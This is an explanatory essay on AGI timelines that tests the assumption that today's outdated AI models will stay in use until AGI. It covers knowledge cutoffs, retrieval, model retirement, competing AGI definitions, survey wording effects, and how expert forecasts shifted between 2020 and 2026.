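# AGI timelines and the assumption that today's outdated AI models will last until AGI

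## What the assumption says and what would make it true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of intellectual work, though forecasters set the threshold in different places. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. The persistence claim is the assumption that today's outdated AI models will last until then. This assumption is informal and has no known standard statement or proponent, so anyone testing it must first decide what it means.

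The events of 3 January 2026 show how a person might come to hold the assumption. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and within hours the technology magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid and got the reply "That didn't happen." That version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, which means its training data contained little or nothing from after that date. A user who got this reply could reason that the model is stuck in 2024, that its successors will be stuck in some later year, and that this will go on until somebody builds AGI.

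Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question, and it answered correctly after searching the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly, and attributes the first reply to the product's inconsistent rules for when to search. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, suspected that OpenAI's staff had patched the error, because it was gone when he tried a couple of hours later. Both explanations are hard to check because the companies don't disclose their patches or search rules. But under either explanation, the answer changed while the underlying model probably did not. Marcus also notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the error, which is evidence against the idea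 that a training date alone determines what a chatbot can answer.

### How developers make, serve and replace a model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units with connections between them. The strengths of those connections are numbers called weights, which hold what the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. Developers first collect and clean examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good outputs, alternating this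 with tests until the model meets their specification.

The public uses AI models as part of larger systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, filters and web access. Much of the trouble with the persistence claim comes from confusing models with systems.

After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. A conversation gives the model new input but doesn't change its weights, so the next user starts from the same place. Developers can also keep using a dated version, called a snapshot, so that their software behaves the same way over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* lists a snapshot dated 13 November 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, more than thirteen months earlier. Product names identify a model less reliably than snapshots do. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI switched the model behind the name "chat-latest",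 and software that used this name began reaching a different model without any change to its code.

Retrieval is the usual remedy for a training cutoff. The system fetches current documents or search results and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. The weights don't change, so the same question tomorrow needs another search.

Providers replace a model in two steps. They first deprecate it, which means they announce that they will withdraw it, but it still works. They later retire it, which OpenAI calls shutdown, and requests to it then fail. OpenAI promises at least six months between these steps for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. For example, it announced GPT-5's retirement on 11 June 2026 and set the shutdown for 11 December. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* has defined a deprecated model as one closed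 to new customers but open to existing ones, while newer Anthropic wording describes it as functional but no longer recommended. Under all these definitions, people may still be using a deprecated model every day.

### Three readings of the claim

Under the **same-model reading**, the assumption literally means that the models in use today will still be in use when AGI arrives. It would be false if those models were retired before then.

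"In use" needs a threshold, however. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall it. Some old models also remain available to developers. When the British fact-checkers Full Fact found errors in Gemini's answers, a Google spokesperson objected that the testers had reached out-of-date models through a developer channel that most people don't use. If one copy on a hobbyist's computer counts as use, this reading is nearly impossible to refute and not very interesting. A fairer test is whether providers still serve today's models, or whether many people and businesses still rely on them.

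Testing it also means comparing two uncertain dates, and here it matters that a timeline is properly a spread of probability over years. Public statements often fall short of that. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* relays the view of Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AGI could be two to three years off. That is a range with no probabilities attached. It leaves open how likely he thinks 2035 is, or never. With a full spread, the chance that a given model is still in use when AGI arrives is a sum over the possible years:

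$$P(\text{in use at AGI}) = \sum_t P(\text{AGI in year } t) \times P(\text{in use in year } t \mid \text{AGI in year } t)$$

Some invented numbers show why one date won't do. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within two years, another 25% over the three years after that, and leaves the other half for later. The median date, the point by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, is five years away. Suppose also that a model has a 60% chance of still being in service if AGI arrives in the first period, 10% in the second, and none after that. The sum is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 17.5%. Someone who looked only at the median date would have said 10%. The early part of the spread does most of the work, because an early AGI leaves less time for retirement. (The condition in the second factor is there for a reason too. A world on the verge of AGI may also be one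 in which companies replace their models faster.)

The **stale-knowledge reading** is that models may change, but whichever model is in use will have out-of-date knowledge until AGI arrives. If "knowledge" means what the weights hold, a widely used model short of AGI would refute this reading if its training cutoff stayed within days of the present. If it means what a user can get out of the system, reliable answers about this week's events would refute it, even if every answer came from a search. A person who complains about a chatbot's stale answers has probably not chosen between these very different standards.

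Under the **no-learning reading**, the assumption is that deployed models will not learn lastingly from use until AGI arrives. A deployed system short of AGI would refute this if it learned a fact or skill while working and still had it months later, without losing earlier abilities. Search doesn't qualify because it makes no lasting change to the model.

One of the three readings can be true while another is false, and existing products already show some of the combinations. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 the same cutoff, January 2026. A customer who moved from one to the next got a new model each time, but no newer knowledge in the weights. The same was true of the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic listed with the same August 2025 cutoff. So the stale-knowledge reading can still be true if today's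 models all disappear, even though the same-model reading would then be false.

A model with frozen weights can also give current answers. *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana, describes an example from November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had a day's early access to Google's Gemini 3. Its pre-training data ran only through 2024, and its replies gave the year as 2024. Karpathy supplied news articles, images and Google search results from 2025, but the replies called them fake. He then noticed that he had left the search tool off. After he turned it on, the replies gave the correct year. This is one man's account of one conversation, but in it the output went from a year behind to current without any change to the weights. The 2025 articles he supplied earlier had not corrected the answer, so giving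 a model current text does not guarantee that its answer will reflect that text.

Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe a larger test of this in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Over fourteen days in February 2026, the researchers asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting in six regional services. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly. Over 70% of all errors came from failing to find relevant content or from using a related but different source. When a chatbot retrieved the right source, it almost always answered correctly. The underlying paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), compares these results with about 60% for the best systems on a real-time news test in 2022 and the low 80s by 2024. Those tests used different questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain,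 but it is hard to doubt that accuracy has improved.

The test conditions were favorable, however. Free-form answers scored 16–17% lower than multiple choice, average accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, and GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19% when the researchers added a subtle falsehood to the question. These results mostly reflect weaknesses in search and in handling misleading questions, neither of which is simply a matter of when training stopped, but they still give some support to the looser version of the stale-knowledge reading.

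In another combination, so far hypothetical, a model could retain what it learns from an accountant's corrections to its spreadsheets but still give the wrong name for the prime minister, because its work never involved the subject. Such a model would be a counterexample to the no-learning reading but not to the stale-knowledge reading.

### The argument and its premises

Stated as fairly as possible, the case for the persistence claim runs like this:

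1. A model's weights stay fixed after training.
2. The world changes.
3. So every deployed model goes out of date.
4. Nothing short of AGI will change this.

Marcus has published the view closest to this assumption. He writes that "pure LLMs" (large language models with nothing added) are "inevitably stuck in the past", and that companies are left to patch one error after another. This amounts to the first three steps. He does not connect these claims to the arrival of AGI, so he does not advocate the full assumption.

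Premise 1 describes normal practice between releases, but "fixed after training" is too strong because developers sometimes train a released model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists continual fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts as ways to keep large models current without repeating pre-training. However, a company fine-tuning a model and releasing the result is different from a model learning on the job. Whether a model can feasibly do that is a question for research on continual learning, which means lasting improvement after the original training without losing earlier abilities.

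Nobody disputes premise 2, but how much it matters depends on the subject. A training cutoff two years ago makes a model unreliable on the current version of a software library but doesn't affect its answers about Latin grammar.

Step 3 follows if "model" means the weights, but not if it means the system around them, as the two replies about Maduro show. Developers also keep replacing models, so the models in use, taken together, need not fall further and further behind. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Models* listed its flagship models with cutoffs between 30 April and 1 June of that year, roughly six months earlier, and listed web search for each of them. The evidence that bears on this step is records of cutoffs and of service lives (the time from a model's release to its retirement), which can show a gap that stays small even though it never closes.

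The argument depends most on Premise 4, which has the least support. It is a universal claim about future engineering, so a single counterexample would refute it, such as a training cycle so short that the lag stops mattering or a modest system that learns from experience. The best support is probably the view, which Tom's Guide attributes to Hassabis, that continuous learning is among the problems researchers must solve before AGI. But that view makes learning a requirement for AGI, while Premise 4 needs something closer to the reverse, that lasting learning won't arrive without AGI. A requirement can be met years ahead, as when petrol engines were running long before anyone used a light engine for powered flight. The no-learning reading comes true if continual learning is the last problem solved, because it then arrives together with AGI. If researchers solve it early, the reading is false,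 though Hassabis could still be right. The evidence to look for is therefore progress in continual learning and the order in which forecasters expect researchers to solve the remaining problems.

The word "until" also implies that AGI will end the problem, which depends partly on how AGI is defined. A system with fixed weights and very good search might pass a test that rewards performance on intellectual tasks, in which case stale weights would persist after AGI arrives. AGI's arrival would not take older models out of use either. OpenAI charges a hundred times as much per unit of text for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, as for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest flagship. Customers with simple, high-volume work already have good reason to buy the weaker model, and they might continue to do so after AGI.

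## What counts as AGI and how the definition moves the date

How long today's models would have to last "until AGI" depends on what a forecaster means by AGI. Someone who says 2030 and someone who says 2050 may expect the same progress and disagree only about when to call it AGI. So it helps to set out each forecaster's definition before comparing their dates.

Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts, has two questions about general AI. The older one began as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, but the site now calls that milestone only "weakly general AI". The harder one is about the "first general AI system". Manifold, a play-money betting site, copies its criteria for *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition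 for the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records).

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest AI Impacts survey in a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks published AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. Demis Hassabis and his Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg each define AGI by their own threshold.

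| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One unified software system can pass the kind of Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) that would win the Loebner Silver Prize; score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what a pronoun refers to; reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data; and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play |
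| First general AI system | One unified software system can pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose it; assemble a complicated model car from instructions, given suitable robot hardware; score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt |
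| AGI (LEAP) | A commercially available system can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each; running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labor |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
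| Full automation of labor | Every occupation is one that unaided machines can carry out better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its coding AI |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | An artificial agent can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do |
| AGI (Hassabis) | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities; his suggested test is whether a system with knowledge only up to 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 |

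### Four ways in which the definitions differ

These thresholds differ in whether they are based on performance or the ability to learn, whether they include physical work, which humans the system is compared with, and whether it must be affordable or merely possible.

| Milestone | Performance or learning | Work covered | Human standard | Cost or availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Performance, with limits on practice | Mental | Typical college-educated person | No condition |
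| First general AI system | Performance | Mental and physical | Tasks that at least some humans can do | No condition |
| AGI (LEAP) | Performance | Mental | 90th-percentile professional | On sale, at up to five times human cost |
| Both AI Impacts milestones | Performance | Mental and physical | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| Automated Coder | Performance | Programming | Programmers at a leading AI company | Useful enough for that company to depend on |
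| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Performance | Mental | Typical person | No condition |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Performance, with a test of original discovery | Mental | Einstein, in his test | No condition |

Nearly all of these definitions describe what a system can do, not how it gained that ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, also defines AGI by measurable task performance rather than by autonomous pursuit of goals or economic transformation. It warns that other framings lead to different forecasts.

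The SAT and Atari conditions in Metaculus's easier question are a partial exception, because they limit how much the system may practice. They could also delay the official date for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition as written. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one bettor bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" rule. AI companies probably have little commercial reason to work on either.

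Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the opposite worry about the harder question, that a rigid model that can't create new capabilities for itself might still meet all the criteria. Traders put a 76% chance on the question turning out too weak, but the market was tiny, used play money, and had its creator as the judge.

The model car requirement adds physical work to the harder question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this makes the definition too strict in one respect, since robotics lags behind and a system might do remote jobs or help with scientific research long before it can assemble anything. The article also argues that the definition is too loose in another respect, because it doesn't require pursuing a goal over a long period or having new scientific insights. A system could therefore satisfy the definition and still be unable to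 do most remote jobs. If both criticisms are right, the Metaculus date could fall before or after AI gains the abilities most people care about. In July 2026 the site's forecasters put the harder milestone in 2032, about four years after the easier one, and some of that gap may come from waiting for better robots.

The choice of human standard matters at least as much, and Legg and Hassabis use very different ones. A person of ordinary ability would meet Legg's standard by definition, but almost nobody who has ever lived, including nearly all physicists, would pass Hassabis's test. Hassabis's test also bears on the persistence claim, because out-of-date knowledge alone doesn't disqualify a model under it. A system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 could still be AGI, even though it would be more out of date than any chatbot on the market.

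LEAP's standard falls between the two, but the Forecasting Research Institute words it inconsistently. The main text of its report sets the threshold at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes the same forecast as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's threshold is much higher, since a large country has thousands of accountants, for example, above the 90th percentile. The footnote also leaves out the cost limit. The main text's definition is more detailed and is presumably the one that panelists answered, with the footnote as a loose summary, but a journalist who read only the footnote would report the higher threshold.

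Definitions also differ in how much of the world's mental work they cover. LEAP's definition covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a single holdout, such as judges or psychotherapists, could postpone AGI for years. *My AI Opinions*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. To compare several researchers' predictions, the forecasting company FutureSearch used a loose definition, under which AI must be able to automate most purely cognitive labor at better quality, speed and cost than humans.

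The definitions also differ on cost. Suppose a human professional costs $60 an hour and a system does the same work better for $200. The system meets LEAP's cost condition, which allows up to $300, but fails AI Impacts' condition until its price drops below $60. Under Hassabis's definition, it would count at any price.

None of these cost conditions requires employers to adopt the system. Alexander treats adoption separately. His "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 50% chance of the capability by 2034 and a 50% chance that the gap is less than ten years. This puts the median date for adoption probably somewhere around 2044, though the estimate is rough because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. A reader who agrees with Alexander about the technology but thinks of AGI as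 the moment when machines do most office work should therefore expect it roughly a decade later than his headline figure.

### What two wordings did to one survey

AI Impacts has surveyed the same population of researchers with two versions of the AGI timeline question, and the wording changed the dates they predicted.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, describes the latest round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

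In the 2024 survey, the combined answers reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents and 2061 in the 2016 survey. For full automation of labor, the 2024 answers didn't reach 50% until 2098. The 56-year gap between the two milestones is much larger than the 19 years by which the date for high-level machine intelligence moved between the 2016 and 2024 surveys.

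The two definitions look similar, but their forecast dates are 56 years apart. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes the difference in the 2023 round. High-level machine intelligence is about tasks, and arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor is about occupations, and an occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines "can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

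If anything, logic puts the dates in the opposite order. An occupation is made up of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they can do every task in every occupation, so high-level machine intelligence should bring full automation of labor with it, if full automation hasn't already happened. In terms of probability, for any year $t$:

$$P(\text{full automation by } t) \geq P(\text{high-level machine intelligence by } t)$$

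The 50% date for full automation should then be 2042 or earlier, not 2098. "Every task" would seem to include running a law practice for a year, since people do that too. A respondent could defend the later date by reading "task" more narrowly, so that a machine might be able to draft any single clause of a contract and answer any single client's email but still be unable to run the practice.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants were asked about high-level machine intelligence and others about full automation, so no individual necessarily held both views. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, and the group asked about automation tended to give much later dates in earlier rounds too. According to Portfolio, the survey says it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that differences in definition and framing may account for part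 of it.

AI Impacts asked whether machines *could* do each occupation better and more cheaply, and told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment takes time, so this requirement would explain the gap if respondents had it in mind. Some may have, despite the instructions. If so, they answered a different question from the one AI Impacts meant to ask, which is a reason to trust the 2098 date less.

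Another possibility is that the word "occupation" changes what people imagine. Someone asked about "every task" might picture a very capable machine and estimate when it will be built, while someone asked about every occupation might think of the hardest one, such as surgeon, nanny or priest, and estimate when that will be automated. This is a guess, but it fits a pattern in the 2023 results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 10% dates for the two milestones of 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart, but 50% dates of 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart, so the groups disagreed mostly about how long the final stage would take.

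The gap has also shrunk, from over a century in 2022, when the 50% date for full automation was 2164, to 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Perhaps researchers find it easier to imagine machines doing whole jobs now that they have seen machines do parts of jobs.

If equally informed researchers give answers 56 years apart to questions that should have nearly the same answer, then neither date rests on a very firm model of the future, including the 2042 date that newspapers like to quote. So the gap does not show that the two events really lie that far apart. According to Portfolio, the authors think the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, and the field had changed a great deal by then. As in earlier rounds, the dates assume that science continues without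 major disruption.

Analysts also have to use judgment when they process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then has to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose three researchers give AGI a 60%, 50% and 1% chance of arriving by 2040. The middle researcher's 50% date is 2040, but the three probabilities for that year average only 37%, so a curve that averages all three will reach 50% some years later. Both methods are valid, but an analyst can apply the same one to both of the AI Impacts questions, so this choice is unlikely to explain most of a 56-year gap.

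### GPT-6 Astra as a hard case

In September 2026, the definitions of AGI had to be applied to an actual candidate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr published in Greek.

The strongest evidence for such a claim was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players are put in small game-like environments without instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Humans can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes its moves back. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the fair basis for comparison because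 it is the same for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that scores on it can hardly go higher. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Both statements can be true, because failing a test can show that a system lacks an ability any AGI would need, but a perfect score removes only that one reason to think the system isn't AGI.

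Which score matters depends on whether a definition counts only the model as the AI or also the software around it, a distinction that also mattered for ChatGPT's answers about Venezuela. LEAP refers to a commercially available "system" and Metaculus to a "unified software system". A company's own memory software is hard to exclude from either, which would make 99.9% the relevant score. A reasonable objection is that if engineers have to build a special harness before a model can do a new kind of task, some of the generality belongs to the engineers. Whether that applies to Astra depends on how widely useful OpenAI's features are, which a score on one benchmark can't establish.

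Even a score of 99.9% leaves most of the definitions in the table unsatisfied or untested. It is probably most relevant to Legg's minimal AGI, because ordinary people can work out an unfamiliar game, and a system that couldn't would have a conspicuous gap. LEAP would require Astra to outperform a 90th-percentile tax lawyer and do the same in every other office occupation, and the score is very little evidence of that. It is no evidence that Astra could assemble a model car. It also can't show whether Astra could have arrived at general relativity, since the model's training data already covers the theory extensively.

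AI researchers disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including activities it wasn't trained for. By that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and came almost two years after AI Impacts' survey, so the contrast with 2042 can't be attributed to the definition alone. But "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower bar than "every task", so a respondent could consistently say that AGI exists in Cybernews' sense and is decades away in AI Impacts'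 sense.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

The State of AI Report 2026, an annual review of the industry, includes the prediction "AGI 2027", which can't be scored on its own. About a fifth of Cybernews' respondents could say it had come true before 2027 began, while someone using Hassabis's definition could look at the same systems on the last day of 2027 and call it false. The phrase also leaves open whether a system inside a company's laboratory would count, or only one the public can use. To make the prediction scorable, a forecaster would have to say which threshold applies, who checks it, and by when.

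Metaculus uses fixed tests to decide whether a system counts as AGI, but a system could pass or fail them for the wrong reasons. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" instead relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one would-be bettor rejected that rule, saying that industry experts are biased.

LEAP also uses a vote, but of its own panel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen. A panelist who expects the technology in 2035 but thinks most colleagues won't accept that it meets the definition until 2040 should answer 2040. The experts' median date, assuming a majority agrees this century, is 2050, and it therefore includes some time for panelists to be persuaded.

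A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which concerns another use of this kind of wording, points out that researchers often ask "third-person" questions, about what others will say, because respondents answer more honestly when they feel less pressure to give a socially acceptable view. When the question is about the date of AGI, though, the answer mixes a forecast about machines with a forecast about the panel's opinion. A company that wants to know when its software will be obsolete needs the forecast about machines. The panel's opinion could lag years behind the technology if experts are slow to change their minds, or run ahead of it if an impressive product convinces them too soon.

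## When experts expect AGI and how accurate they have been

Today's models would need to stay in use for two or three more years to last until AGI if Demis Hassabis is right, and for about 25 years if the median expert on the LEAP panel is right.

Hassabis gave his latest AGI estimate to The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October 2026, which Tom's Guide interprets as 2028 or 2029. In September, Shane Legg was "comfortable" with an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and called it premature to say that AGI already exists, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) contains the AI Futures Project's newest forecasts. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) rules out AGI this decade.

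| Forecaster | When stated | Milestone | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the forecaster | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | No probability given |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% chance by 2028 | None stated |
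| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median August 2028 | System must pass the site's fixed tests |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | System must pass the site's fixed tests |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% chance by 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI (LEAP) | Median 2047 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
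| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI (LEAP) | Median 2050, middle half 2039–2065 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Gary Marcus | Mid-2026 | AGI as Hassabis defines it | Not this decade | No probability given |

Metaculus forecasts change a good deal. On 20 June 2026, the median date for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028. An undated copy of the Metaculus question list gives 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system. The copy must be later than June, because it shows 65 more comments on the weakly general AI question than there were then. If it dates from the autumn, the forecast for the first general AI system came forward by almost two years in a few months.

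### What LEAP's condition does to its median

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this wave of the LEAP survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts on the panel include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and forecast 2047 for the year.

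It is easy to read 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. But that date leaves out the futures in which no majority forms this century, and the median expert gives those a 20% chance. Putting them back takes one multiplication, where "AGI" stands for the panel's agreement that it exists:

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = P(\text{AGI before 2100}) \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before 2100})$$

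This gives an overall chance of 20% for 2039, 40% (0.80 × 0.50) for 2050 and 60% for 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80). That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so a straight line puts the unconditional median at about 2057. Without the condition, the headline date would be about seven years later. The calculation is rough, because the median panelist on one question may not be the median panelist on the other.

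By contrast, the time it takes to persuade panelists makes the headline date later. The two effects partly cancel, but nobody has measured this second effect.

A wide spread of AGI dates would remain even if everyone knew which expert to trust. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed its panel's early forecasts on a range of AI questions and found that roughly half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

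### How the dates moved between 2020 and 2026

In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2051. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that they later moved this up to January 2026. By February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was October 2027. January 2026 passed without any system meeting the criteria.

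OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, shortened many people's timelines in late 2024 and early 2025. Developers train such models by having them attempt problems with checkable answers many times and rewarding the successful attempts. They also give the models time to work through a problem before answering. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years.

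People became less optimistic about AI progress in the second half of 2025. The industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would also improve them at tasks that are hard to check, such as organising an event, but mostly it didn't. Analysts also concluded that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking time, which uses computing power on every question. Companies could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred. The training was also inefficient, because a model might produce hundreds of pages of reasoning and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated that this kind of training might be a millionth as compute-efficient as ordinary pre-training.

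According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median for the harder milestone moved 28 months later over a year, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033. But Metaculus's own page showed July 2032 in February 2025. From that date, the forecast moved by only 16 months, so the change may have been smaller than people remember.

The next swing began in December 2025, when programmers found that they could leave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to do substantial projects on its own. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that his explanation of the longer timelines might be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. He attributes the improvement simply to more data and computing power, which made the model less likely to fail at any one step of a long task. Small gains in reliability add up quickly over many steps.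 A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time, and raising its accuracy per step to 99.9% raises its completion rate to about 90%.

Wiblin adds that, as far as he could tell, researchers had made no progress on the supposed obstacles, including continual learning. So forecasters moved their predicted AGI dates earlier while deployed models still didn't learn lastingly from use. That makes it a little more plausible that models could remain this way until AGI.

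Timelines shortened again in November 2026. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz still thinks that milestone probably won't arrive in 2027. He also criticises people who needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

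There are good reasons not to move that far on one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. OpenAI then published richer data on a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Anthropic may really be different, but it seems more likely that at least one of the measurements is fairly inaccurate.

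LEAP's panelists have changed their views much less than the commentators have. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. All of these answers predate METR's report on Anthropic.

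Hassabis moved in both directions:

| When he spoke | His estimate | Calendar years | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 | 80,000 Hours |
| December 2025 | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
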